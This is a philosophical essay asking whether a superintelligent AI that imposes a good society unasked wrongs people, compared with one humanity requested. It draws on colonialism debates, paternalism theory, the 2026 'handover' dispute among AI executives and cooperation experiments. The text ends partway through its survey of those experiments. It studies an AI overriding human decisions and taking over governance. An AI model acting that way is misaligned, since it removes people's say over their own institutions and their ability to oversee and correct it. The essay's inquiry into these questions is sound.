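# Asking AI for a utopia or having one imposed: consent by humanity and who counts as the author

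## What is being compared, and why would it matter who asked?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some of the people trying to build it hope it could cure most diseases, end poverty and govern better than any existing government. This raises an old question in political philosophy. Does a good social order wrong the people who live in it, or lose some of its worth, if it comes from a benefactor rather than from them? The usual answer has been that supposedly benevolent rulers tend to be neither very benevolent nor very competent, so the question seldom arises about a ruler who is both. That answer may not apply to a superintelligent AI.

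Suppose two societies are identical except in how they came about. In both, nobody dies of malaria or cancer, and nobody goes hungry. The courts are quick and fair, people work only if they want to, and every home has a park within walking distance. If it still matters who asked for each society, the reason can't be a difference in their laws, hospitals or parks, because those are the same.

The supposition needs two refinements. First, the laws that stay the same have to include those about who may change the laws. Otherwise we could end up comparing a democracy with a dictatorship instead of comparing origins. Second, what the inhabitants know cannot stay quite the same unless someone lies to them, because they will remember whether they built their society or woke up in it. Some of the difference in how the two populations feel about their lives will come from those memories, even though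 every hospital is identical.

Five histories cover most of the possibilities.

| Case | What happens | Who settles the content | Can humanity refuse beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unasked provision | The AI builds the society without asking anyone | The AI | No |
| Offered provision | The AI proposes the society and builds it only after humanity accepts | The AI | Yes, with the plan in view |
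| Open request | Humanity asks the AI to make things good | The AI | Yes, by not asking, but without a plan to look at |
| Detailed request | Humanity settles the main features and asks the AI to carry them out | Humanity, apart from the details | Yes |
| Built by people | People design and build the society themselves | Humanity | Yes, at every stage |

The table's order, from less human involvement to more, is roughly right at the two ends and doubtful in the middle. Under offered provision, people see what they are getting before they agree to it, though they had no part in devising it. Under an open request, people take the first step but find out what they have asked for only when it arrives. Anyone who cares mostly about initiative will rank the open request above offered provision, and anyone who cares mostly about informed agreement will reverse that order. The detailed request also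 covers a wide range. A constitution that people argued over for twenty years, with the AI as builder, is close to people doing the work themselves, while a list of ten wishes is hardly more than an open request.

In the table, "humanity" means something that can ask, accept and refuse as one person does. It is not obvious that eight billion people can do any of those things. For now it helps to assume they can, because several of the puzzles would remain even if there were only one person to ask.

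### Two complaints

The history of a thing can matter even when no inspection would reveal it, and it can matter in different ways. If one of two bicycles of the same make is stolen, its owner has a grievance against the thief. Suppose instead that there are two finished crosswords, and one solver copied the answers from the back page. The copying need not have wronged anyone, but the copied crossword isn't worth much as a finished crossword, because most of the point was in the solving.

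People who object to an AI's utopia often conflate two complaints. One is that the AI wronged people by not asking them. The other is that the result lacks a value it would have had if it were their own work. When an AI provides a utopia unasked, these may both be true, but they call for different remedies. A sincere offer that people freely accept should resolve the first complaint. It may do nothing about the second, which would require people to do more of the deciding or building themselves. They might then have to wait longer and accept a worse result.

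The complaint about consent and the complaint about authorship can each arise without the other. Suppose a woman comes home after a week away to find that her neighbour has dug up her garden and replanted it beautifully. He has wronged her, even if the roses are better than hers were. If he had asked and she had agreed, she would have no grievance, but the garden would still be his design. Suppose instead that she had drawn a plan for the garden years ago and put it away, and that he found it and carried it out exactly, without asking her. He would still have wronged her, because it was her garden and she had not decided to go ahead. But she would be, to a considerable extent, the garden's author, which she would not be if she had merely agreed to his design.

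Consent plainly bears on the complaint about wronging, since its purpose is to permit what would otherwise wrong someone. It is much less clear whether consent also bears on the complaint about missing value, and the comparison between asking for a utopia and having one imposed depends largely on the answer.

The second complaint may apply to some parts of a society and not others. A sceptic will call it empty because, while the value of a crossword lies in solving it, a hospital exists to cure people, and the parent of a sick child does not care who designed it. That is a fair point about hospitals, but it is less obviously true of a constitution, or of a people's decision about what sort of lives to make easy and what sort to make hard, where the deciding might be part of what people value. Even someone who finds the second complaint convincing need not apply it to malaria vaccines.

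### Consent, authorization, authorship and paternalism

Consent is an act that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A dentist who drills into a patient's tooth without the patient's consent commits assault. Because consent is an act, a favourable attitude is not enough. If someone drives away a friend's car without permission, he has taken it, even if the friend would gladly have lent it. Consent also doesn't change who does the deed, so when a patient agrees to a filling, the dentist is still the one who fills the tooth.

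Authorization means giving someone else the authority to act in your name. Someone who gives a solicitor power of attorney to sell a flat is bound by the contract the solicitor signs, even if they haven't read it. Authorization creates a closer tie than consent does, since a dentist who drills with a patient's consent is not acting in the patient's name. It can also be riskier, because the person who grants the authority is responsible for choices they never saw.

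The author of an outcome is the one whose judgement and will shaped it, not merely someone who permitted it. If a father lets his daughter choose the colour of her bedroom and she picks orange, she is the author of that choice, though he permitted it. The idea seems to apply to groups as well, and a people that shapes its own institutions and future by its own decisions has what one can call collective self-authorship. The political use is the original one. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* traces the word "autonomy" to the ability of a Greek city to give itself its own laws. Drawing on the historian of philosophy J. B. Schneewind, the essay adds that for most of its history European moral thought was occupied with whom one must obey and why, and that the answer was nearly always God, nature or a rational cosmic order. Kant then made self-determination the cornerstone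 of human dignity. This history is a reason for some caution about the second complaint, because not everyone has found it obvious that a good law ought also to be one's own. A person who thinks the best law comes from God may not see why a perfect law from outside should lack anything.

Paternalism is overriding or bypassing someone's judgement for their good. A wife who quietly throws away her husband's cigarettes is acting paternalistically, even if she is right that smoking harms him. Paternalism isn't always wrong (few people would blame a host for hiding a drunk guest's car keys), but it needs a justification that ordinary help does not. If an AI gave humanity a utopia without being asked, it would be acting paternalistically toward everyone. Offering one need not be paternalistic, so long as the offer is honest and people really can turn it down.

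### The dispute of November 2026

This question could seem purely academic until late 2026, when people at the leading AI companies began to argue in public about something close to it. They discussed it under the name "handover", meaning humanity's deliberate transfer of ultimate decision-making to superintelligent AI.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), published on 11 November, raised the question of consent most directly, and it came from outside the AI companies. Teslo described handover as a common and supposedly optimistic vision in San Francisco, in which humanity cedes control of its future to a godlike AI and people live on as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. Teslo could not tell what would be left of democracy, which is mostly a worry about losing something valuable, or at what point most people would have agreed to the handover,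 which is a worry about wronging them. The essay opens with an unnamed employee of a large AI lab, who told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. This is thin evidence of how widespread the view is, since Teslo had moved to the city only three weeks before. Teslo also allowed that people close to a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society, and that concrete accounts of handover are hard to find. One short version is a prompt, about as open as a request can be, that Scott Alexander, a prominent blogger, suggests giving to an AI once its makers are satisfied that it is safe: "please arrange the world as you see fit".

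Handover concerns who makes the decisions once a society exists, while the five cases concern how the society came about. An AI could build a utopia unasked and then leave the voters in charge of it, or humanity could build its own utopia and then give an AI the final say. The two overlap when an open request has no end date, so that the AI goes on arranging things as it sees fit.

An Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, found with the company's AI, Claude. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded that such a result might open an era of AI that people are not prepared for. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He denied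 that such a future was inevitable. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, and he called for technology that would leave all humans with greater agency.

Three days later, the news site Axios ran a story about Anthropic itself, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people, it reported that a common view inside the company favours surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that some employees have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. The story also cites an old product-vision slide, which came out in litigation, that described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said on the record that the expectation of handover is extraordinarily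 common in AI safety circles. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished governance from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that giving AI more latitude in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives, but that companies may need to slow or stop some deployments.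 According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compared the matter to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its story.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post did not address his own earlier remarks. Most of those remarks, as Mills lists them, are more consistent with the denial than the headlines suggest. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which sounds more like automating a task than like governing. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. This is a notable concession, because it treats deciding as valuable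 apart from the quality of the decision. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the denial. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered it as one possible future, and said that the AI's standards could derive from human values.

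Earlier in the month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at the DealBook Summit, Castro reported. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that if curing cancer requires people to lose all agency, control and voice in the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch". On 30 November he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up. In the proposal, which Constantin (2026) covered in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

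Altman, Amodei and Wang all oppose handover on the record, while Axios did not name the people inside Anthropic it described as supporting it. Two commentators doubt that the public statements settle much. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the leaders of every company know the public does not want handover but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Outsiders can do little to test Williams's charge of insincerity, but Mowshowitz's criticism would stand even if the executives all meant what they said.

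The executives' objections are also ambiguous. If Altman means only that people would refuse this sales pitch, a better offer that people accepted would answer his objection. If he means that no cure could make up for losing a voice in the future, their acceptance would not answer it. Amodei wants AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", but a democratic process could end in a vote for handover, and his principle alone does not settle whether to honour the result.

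## What is wrong with a good society that nobody asked for?

Unasked provision raises the most obvious objection of the five histories, because the AI builds the society without consulting anyone. Walzer (1980) discusses a similar case in *The Moral Standing of States*, which defends the view that foreign armies should nearly always stay out of other countries, even badly governed ones. Four critics had complained that this view protects tyrants. To set aside the killing that any invasion involves, whatever its aims, Walzer invented a case in which nobody fires a shot.

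Walzer imagines an Algeria where revolutionaries take power promising a secular democracy with equal rights. The revolution instead produces a military dictatorship and religious republic that allows no civil or political liberties, brutally represses people and puts women back under patriarchal authority. The regime has never faced a free vote, but it has deep roots in the country's history and religion. The Swedish government has a chemical that would turn everyone who drank it into a Swedish-style social democrat. Putting it in the water supply would wipe out the Algerians' own political and religious culture and leave them with no sense of loss. They would gain the knowledge, ability and will to create a new regime that respected civil liberties and treated women as equals. Walzer assumes his readers think Swedish social democracy far better than the dictatorship, but he is certain that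 the Swedes should not use the chemical.

Walzer's main reason is that the Algerians' religion and politics are values for them, even though no individual Algerian picked them from a range of alternatives, and an outsider's preference for something else cannot override that. This rests on his view that a right assigns a decision to someone. A woman's rights over her own life mean that officials may not make certain choices for her, even if they mean well, and a community's right to govern itself protects its political choices in the same way. Protecting those choices only when they turn out well would defeat the purpose. A government that let people choose their religion only if they chose the correct one would not be protecting their freedom to choose. Walzer admits his conclusion sounds paradoxical, since it gives the Algerians a right to a state that violates their rights, but he thinks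 such a state is "the only kind of state that they are likely to call their own".

Walzer's real example, Nicaragua, shows more clearly what an intervention might destroy. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and won a second in the summer of 1979. In between, they negotiated to broaden their movement, which required them to commit themselves fairly explicitly to the kind of regime they would set up. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, Walzer argues, it would have cut this bargaining short, and the foreign state and its favourite faction would have determined the character of the new government. An outsider who delivers a finished society spares people a struggle, but they may work out what they want through that struggle.

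Another part of Walzer's case applies less well to a superintelligent AI. He thinks foreigners should normally presume that a government fits its people, partly because they know too little about the country's history, loyalties and resentments to judge otherwise. A superintelligence might understand all of these better than the inhabitants do. It might well decide correctly, so the objection would have to be that the decision was not its to make.

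### Whose rights come first?

The critics thought Walzer had given communities a protection that belongs to the people inside them. Luban, in *The Romance of the Nation State*, calls the nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. He holds that outsiders may breach a state's sovereignty to protect people's basic rights to security and subsistence. Charles Beitz, another of the four, argued that countries now depend on one another too much for each to count as a relatively self-enclosed political arena. Perhaps the most damaging criticism came later, from McMahan (1996) in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*. He argues that when a government wrongs some of its own citizens, it is absurd to describe this as a single self-determining unit harming itself. The victims do not share a right with their oppressors that covers what the oppressors do to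 them.

Walzer replied to his four original critics that they would give enormous licence to whoever did the enforcing. In practice, the officials of foreign states would make the calculations, or perhaps one day global bureaucrats would. He also thinks that rights become enforceable only where a community has come to recognise them through its own politics. Against Beitz, he cited Yugoslavia, Cuba and Iran as countries whose own politics had changed their course more than outside pressure could.

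This is a strong reply to people who would proclaim a list of rights and then look for an army to impose it, but a much less satisfying one to an Algerian woman who never accepted the regime. Walzer says that even if Algeria had a feminist movement, foreigners could not treat it as representing the whole people until it had won enough support to transform the country on its own. This may take a long time, as he grants, and she might die before it happens.

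Even so, the critics' principle does not obviously justify imposing a utopia. As Walzer reads him, Luban would permit a war for security and subsistence but not for democracy or social justice. Walzer himself allows intervention against massacre, enslavement and mass expulsion. An AI that stopped a massacre unasked could appeal to either of them, and one that fed the starving could appeal to Luban. It would need a further argument to justify redesigning the courts or deciding how much people should work. However, the usual reluctance to intervene for lesser goods comes largely from the harm war does. That reason would not apply if an AI could reform a country without hurting anyone, so the critics' view may permit an AI to do more than an army.

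### The same case without the chemical

The Swedish chemical is a poor test of whether it is wrong to give people good institutions unasked, because two other things might be affecting our reaction. First, the chemical rewrites minds. Most people would object if a neighbour drugged their coffee to make them kinder, and their objection would have nothing to do with self-determination. (In a sense the Algerians would even build the new state themselves, since the chemical gives them the will and ability to do so.) Second, the old regime is so oppressive. This might make us object less, because a reader who wants the dictatorship gone may accept almost any means of removing it.

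Imagine a country that governs itself tolerably well. Its elections are fair, its courts are honest but slow, and its hospitals have long waiting lists. Overnight, an AI replaces the constitution, the tax system, the courts and the health service with better ones. It hurts nobody and tampers with nobody's mind, and everyone remembers how things used to be. The new constitution is as democratic as the old one, and people can amend it by the same majority as before.

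This version lacks most of the horror. It resembles what Emerton and Handfield (2014), in *Understanding the Political Defensive Privilege*, call a "mere change of government", in which one state takes over the government of another without trying to kill or expel its population. They show how little there is to complain about if one counts only the wrongs done to particular individuals. The invader threatens some soldiers and officials with violence unless they make way, which hardly seems enough to justify a war of defence. If they all stepped aside willingly, the invader would not have infringed anyone's rights on this way of counting. Anyone who still thinks the population has a grievance needs another way to explain it.

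Part of Emerton and Handfield's explanation is that states are valuable because they serve their citizens' vital interests, and that outsiders should be modest about judging how well unfamiliar institutions do this. This is sensible advice for foreign governments, but it would give people weaker grounds to object to an AI that thoroughly understood their institutions and improved them.

### Would it last?

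John Stuart Mill gave a more practical reason for leaving other peoples to free themselves. In his 1859 essay "A Few Words on Non-Intervention", he argued that if people do not love liberty enough to win it from their own rulers, they will soon lose any liberty that foreigners win for them, whether to their own government, a general or a group of conspirators. He also thought people were most likely to become strongly attached to liberty while fighting for it. Walzer draws on the same argument when he says rebels should mobilise their own supporters instead of calling in a foreign army.

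Mill's argument is only about whether liberty received from others will last. If it did last, the argument would give no reason to object to it or value it less. Such liberty sometimes does last. Japan, for example, still has a constitution that American occupation officials drafted. A superintelligent AI might be even better at making liberty last, since it could keep defending free institutions after the public had lost interest in them. Mill might have doubted that such a public was free, because its liberty would depend on a guardian's continued goodwill. But that objection is about who holds power once the society exists, and people could make the same objection to a guardian they had asked for.

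In the same essay, Mill excluded peoples he called barbarous from his argument. He also defended British conduct in India, having spent his career at the East India Company. His exception should make us suspicious of similar ones, because any benefactor with a high enough opinion of itself can conclude that the people it wants to help are not yet fit to decide.

### Good government by someone else

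Colonial rule is the closest historical parallel, because colonial governments often claimed to act for the good of the people they ruled. Many of them were brutal, but several philosophers have asked what would have been wrong with colonialism even if the claim had been true. *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, a February 2026 reply, defends this question as distinct from the question of which of colonialism's wrongs was the fundamental one.

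Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, distinguishes two kinds of interest that people have in their institutions. As "takers", they benefit from things like security and courts. As "makers", they want to decide together how to order their common life. A just colonial government could give them everything they need as takers without giving them any part in those decisions. In the interview *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she similarly says that a state has the right to rule only if it protects basic rights and represents its subjects' shared political will.

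Stilz thinks a society can be just and democratic and still be wrongly imposed. She imagines France overthrowing Qaddafi in 2011, annexing Libya, governing it justly and giving every Libyan the same democratic rights as every French citizen. The annexation would still be wrong, she thinks, because the Libyans had no separate say in whether to join. A referendum held beforehand in France and Libya combined would not help, since the French could win it almost by themselves.

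She also offers two real cases. Ireland elected its own members to the British House of Commons from 1801 until independence in 1922, and in the 1950s France gave full citizenship, including the vote, to all adults in Algeria. The Irish and the Algerians still wanted to leave, and people at the time widely saw their independence as a just cause. These cases are weaker evidence than the imaginary one, because Britain and France had conquered these countries and mistreated their inhabitants, which gave them plenty of other reasons to want independence.

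The Libyan case bears on the AI's overnight constitution, which gives people equal votes but does not give them back the say they missed in whether to adopt it. They are better off than the Libyans, who would always be a minority in France, because they can vote to restore the old arrangements. But they now have to organise a majority to get back what they had, whereas the day before, someone would have needed a majority to take it away.

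Stilz often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire. Yet she would consider herself disrespected if the dean overruled their collective decision, even if the dean then appointed the candidate she had preferred. Similarly, a man could get exactly the society he had voted for all his life and still resent how it came about.

Stilz's explanation is that citizens keep a state going together by obeying its laws, paying their taxes and otherwise doing their part. When most of them willingly affirm this cooperation, they can see the state as their common creation, which may or may not be enough to make them its authors. So the strength of the complaint depends partly on people's attitudes. Albert Einstein reportedly regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, rather like dealing with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that if most people felt this way, objections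 to benevolent rule by outsiders would be much weaker, although she expects that most would protest. By the same reasoning, the complaint can fade if people come to affirm an arrangement that someone once forced on them.

People may not always have cared so much about being makers. McMahan cites the philosopher Christopher Morris, who observes that most peoples were ruled by foreigners until the twentieth century, and that most of them seem to have preferred just and efficient foreign rule to unjust or inefficient rule by their own kind. They may have had a maker's interest all along but been unable to act on it. Or the interest may be partly a product of modern politics, in which case it might weaken again among people who grew up under a very competent AI.

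Stilz is less protective of bad governments than Walzer. She will not presume that people affirm their regime unless they can form and express their opinions freely, so the imaginary Algerian dictatorship could not appeal to her account. The Swedes could not appeal to it either, because she gives no weight to manufactured affirmation. Her account applies most strongly to the version without the chemical, where the old government was tolerable and people could say what they thought of it. If a repressive regime would take over when foreign rulers left, she would let their rule continue for a time. But she does not want a colonial power to judge whether its own subjects are ready for independence, and would ideally give that job to an impartial international institution.

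Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* that colonialism is wrong because the coloniser decides alone. She thinks political groups should establish their common arrangements on equal and reciprocal terms, both in how they create the rules and in what the rules say. A benign coloniser may make good rules and still fail to create them on those terms. She compares this to a woman whose parents force her to marry a man who drinks and rules the household harshly. They realise their mistake, end the marriage and force her to marry someone richer, more handsome and more sophisticated. Ypi thinks the second forced marriage is no less wrong, even though the husband is better, because the woman again had no say.

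Ypi argues that people can be morally wrong to turn down a fair offer of political association, and that others may press them to accept it but may not coerce them. This also seems right for a society that refuses a utopia out of stubbornness or suspicion. We can think it is making a terrible mistake without thinking that the AI may go ahead anyway. But Ypi allows that better rules might sometimes offset the wrong of imposing them. On her account, an AI that removed a murderous government unasked could have wronged people and still have done what it should.

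It is less clear whom an AI would wrong by imposing a utopia. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) discusses an objection to Ypi by the philosopher Laura Valentini, who asks whether colonialism denies equal terms to each colonised person or to a collective agent they form together. The second answer looks doubtful for humanity as a whole. McMahan argues that self-determination is an ideal only for groups with some real unity, and he gives the citizens of Sweden and Japan taken together as an example of a group without it. If he is right, an AI that remade the whole world would wrong many separate peoples, or billions of individuals, but perhaps not humanity as such.

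### Taking over someone else's decision

People who doubt that nations have rights can still object on behalf of each person separately. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism, in her 2000 article "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation", supports such an objection. On this account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they regard their own as better. The fault lies in treating someone else's decision as their own to make, so they can be paternalistic without restricting anyone's liberty. They need not even be acting for the other person's good, which makes this account broader than the usual one.

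The overnight constitution fits this description well. Nobody is less free in the morning, and the AI acted because it thought, correctly, that it could design better courts than people could. But being better at something does not put you in charge of it. A stranger would be annoyed if a chess master moved their queen for them, even if it was the winning move.

Shiffrin's account applies only to matters that are properly someone's own, and people can disagree about which matters those are. A woman's choice of career is hers in a way that the safety of her town's drinking water is not. If nobody had a claim to decide a question, an AI that settled it would not be taking the decision away from anyone.

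### Unrequested and unrefusable

The Roman philosopher Seneca would have found it strange to describe the AI's fault as a failure to ask. In *On Benefits*, a first-century treatise on giving and receiving, he held that it is best to anticipate what a person wants, and only second best to give it when they ask. Asking is embarrassing, so someone who has had to ask has already suffered for what they receive. He tells of the philosopher Arcesilaus, who slipped a bag of money under the pillow of a friend too proud to admit that he was poor and ill.

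Between friends, Seneca is right. Filling a friend's freezer while she is in hospital is better than waiting for her to ask. The missing request isn't a wrong at all, not even a small one that the food makes up for. So the AI's fault cannot simply be that nobody asked for the society.

However, the woman can give the food to her neighbours, and Arcesilaus's friend could have given the money back. Seneca thought that nobody owes gratitude for accepting something he was not free to refuse, such as a gift from a tyrant who would treat refusal as an insult. He also thought that a giver who wants to know whether people are willing must let them say no. Although the best gifts may be ones nobody asked for, something people cannot refuse may hardly be a gift. Offered provision is also unrequested, because the AI makes the first move, but people can turn it down.

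The lack of a chance to refuse can't be the whole explanation either. A passer-by who pulls an unconscious man out of a river gives him no chance to refuse, but few people would think the rescuer had wronged him. A man who secretly pays his brother's parking fine also gives him no chance to refuse, but is at worst a little presumptuous.

The number of people an AI acts on seems to matter indirectly, because a society imposed on everyone removes the alternatives. Scale alone doesn't explain the wrong, since hardly anyone would have a serious grievance if the AI quietly wiped out the malaria parasite, while choosing one woman's husband is a grave wrong that affects very few people. But among eight billion people, some would have refused the AI's society, and not all of them foolishly. If the AI had built it in one valley, they could move to the next. Walzer gives a similar reason for hesitating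 before we replace separate states with a single global arena. If politics there became brutal, people would have nowhere to flee and no other system to point to as proof that things could be different. The same is true of a worldwide utopia that turns out to have a flaw, or that merely doesn't suit everyone.

The subject matter makes a larger difference. Marriages, appointments to a university department and constitutions all settle whom people will live or work with, and on what terms. Eradicating malaria leaves those questions to people and saves the lives of some who can then help answer them. The objection is strongest when an AI decides something that was for people to decide and gives them no way to decline. A request from people would avoid this, but so would an honest offer from the AI. Stilz's makers might still be disappointed with an offer, because they would only be accepting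 or rejecting the AI's design.

Many improvements would rescue people but also involve decisions that may be theirs to make. Curing a disease looks like a rescue, but a health service has to decide whom to treat first and who pays, and much longer lives would upset pensions, inheritance and probably marriage. An AI that wanted to leave people's own decisions to them would have to know which decisions those were. If it worked that out alone, it would have taken over one of the most important of them. Stilz's warning about colonial powers seems to apply here, since the benefactor is the wrong party to judge how much of other people's lives it may arrange.

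## Do people treat a chosen rule differently from an identical imposed one?

Stilz concedes that her objection to benevolent outsiders depends partly on how people feel about their institutions, and she expects most people would protest. Economists have tested something like this on a small scale. They let one group choose a rule, impose the same rule on another group, and compare how much each group cooperates.

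Such an experiment can show how people behave under a rule they chose, and a related kind can show what they will give up to choose. Neither can show that a chosen rule is worth more than an imposed one, or that the people who voted for a rule are its authors, since someone else may have written it. The results still matter because most societies depend on people doing more than the law can force them to do. If people do less of this under imposed rules, two societies with identical laws could turn out quite differently.

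### A vote that might not count

Comparing groups that voted for a rule with groups that had no choice isn't enough to show that choosing a rule changes how people behave. A group that votes to punish cheating probably contains more people who dislike cheating, and they might have behaved better under any rule.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each round, a computer randomly paired the members of each group, and each player chose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator earned 10 and the defector 60. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Cooperation fell from 32 per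 cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth.

The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating with a cooperator earns slightly more than defecting (50 points against 48), but cooperating with a defector still earns only 10. A player who wants to earn the most should cooperate only if they are about 94 per cent sure that their partner will. So the fine makes cooperation sensible among people who trust each other, but it can't secure cooperation without that trust.

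After the vote, the computer chose at random whether to count it. If the vote counted, the majority decided whether there would be a fine. If not, the computer decided at random. The players were told whether their votes had counted and whether there would be a fine, but not how many people had voted each way. They then played ten more rounds.

Because everyone voted, even in groups whose votes the computer ignored, Dal Bó and his co-authors could compare people who had voted the same way and were playing under the same fine. The only difference was whether their group had chosen it. In the first round after the vote, these percentages of players cooperated:

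| How the player voted | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer left out the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82 | 58 | 24 | 24 |
| Against the fine | 41 | 42 | 15 | 4 |

Among people who wanted the fine, 82 per cent cooperated when their group had chosen it and 58 per cent when the computer had imposed it, although the rule was identical. A similar gap lasted through the remaining rounds. Among people who had voted against the fine, who had decided made no difference at first. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to having chosen it and 4 to the mix of people in the groups.

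The information that a vote gives players seems to explain only about a fifth of the gap. A player who learns that the group chose the fine also learns that at least half of its members wanted it, and may trust them more. To test this, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 new students, in which the computer usually imposed the fine but players also learned something about the vote. Among supporters who knew that at least two people in their group had voted for the fine, 62.5 per cent cooperated, still well short of 82.

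The finding rests on only 55 supporters in groups that chose the fine and 33 in groups that had it imposed. Among the 23 groups whose votes had tied, the gap was smaller and usually not statistically significant. There was hardly any gap (77 per cent against 76) among supporters who scored above the median in mathematics on the SAT, a university entrance test. Among the others, it was 86 per cent against 38. The researchers take this as further evidence against the information explanation, since they would expect more able players to infer more from a vote. But it also suggests that about half of the supporters may not have cared who chose the rule, although the subgroups are too small to be sure.

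The comparison also differs from unasked provision in two ways. First, everyone in the experiment had been asked, and some then saw a computer ignore their answer, which might annoy people more than never being asked. No such annoyance showed among supporters who ended up without a fine, since they cooperated equally little whether or not the computer had ignored their answer. Second, the computer imposed the fine at random, so nobody could have thought that it had overruled them because it considered its own judgement better, which is what Shiffrin finds objectionable in paternalism.

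### When the effect disappears

Later experiments have produced mixed results. Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, reviewed dozens of them. In many, people cooperated more under rules they had voted for. A considerable number showed no clear effect, and in a few, voting made things worse, especially for people on the losing side. They conclude that the benefit is not an established regularity.

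*Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games* (Gallier, 2017) used the same kind of random override with 402 participants in Germany. Groups of three decided how much of their money to put into a common pot. They voted on a rule requiring everyone to put in all of it, but the fine for breaking the rule was too small to make compliance profitable for a selfish player. Contributions were about twice as high in groups that chose the rule as in groups that rejected it, but almost all of the difference came from the rule itself. Having chosen the rule had no clear effect overall.

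Gallier did find an effect among people who had voted against the rule. They contributed about 15 of their 20 units when the majority's vote had brought the rule in, but only 2 when they knew that the majority wanted the rule and that the computer had ignored the vote and imposed it anyway. This is the reverse of the Brown result, where supporters responded to having a choice and opponents at first did not. If it held up, it would suggest that a fair vote can help reconcile the losers to a rule. But only four people were in the group that contributed 2 units, so this is weak evidence.

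The effect also seems to depend on what people are doing. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the 2010 result with a new statistical method but found nothing similar in an experiment where people did a real task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. *Free riding democracy and sacrifice in the workplace* (2023) likewise describes the effects of voting in such workplace experiments as surprisingly weak. But in *Disincentives from Redistribution*, Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran had people work for money, which was then taxed and shared out, and found that the tax discouraged work much less when people had voted for it. Perhaps having chosen a rule matters mainly when people depend on one another to follow it. If so, we should expect people to pay their taxes differently under an imposed utopia than under a chosen one, but not to differ in solitary activities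 such as practising the piano.

In a version of the Brown game that 280 people played in Hamburg, a leader chose the rule for the group. Cooperation was 17 percentage points higher when the group had elected the leader than when a computer had imposed the same rule, but less than one point higher when a lottery had picked the leader. So having a group member choose the rule was not enough to raise cooperation much, and people seem to have wanted a say in who chose it.

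In another experiment, some participants inherited a rule from earlier participants, who had either voted for it or had it assigned to them. The earlier participants cooperated more under a rule they had chosen, but the heirs did not cooperate more because their predecessors had chosen it. A laboratory can only imitate generations, but if real ones behave similarly, a utopia that humanity asked for would produce more cooperation than an imposed one only while the people who asked for it were alive.

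The effect of voting may also depend on group size. Markussen and Tyran describe an experiment in which voting raised cooperation much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, probably because one person's vote reveals less about a large group. They note that hardly anything is known about whether the effect survives in large electorates. We therefore can't extrapolate with much confidence from small groups of students to eight billion people.

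### The Chinese experiment

Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, found what seems to be the opposite in China, where people cooperated most under an imposed rule. They recruited 150 students in Beijing and 149 workers from a factory in Hubei. Their common-pot game was much the same as Gallier's, and both were adapted from an earlier experiment in Switzerland. On average, people contributed 47 per cent of their money with no rule, 50 per cent when they could vote on the rule and 60 per cent when the experimenters imposed it.

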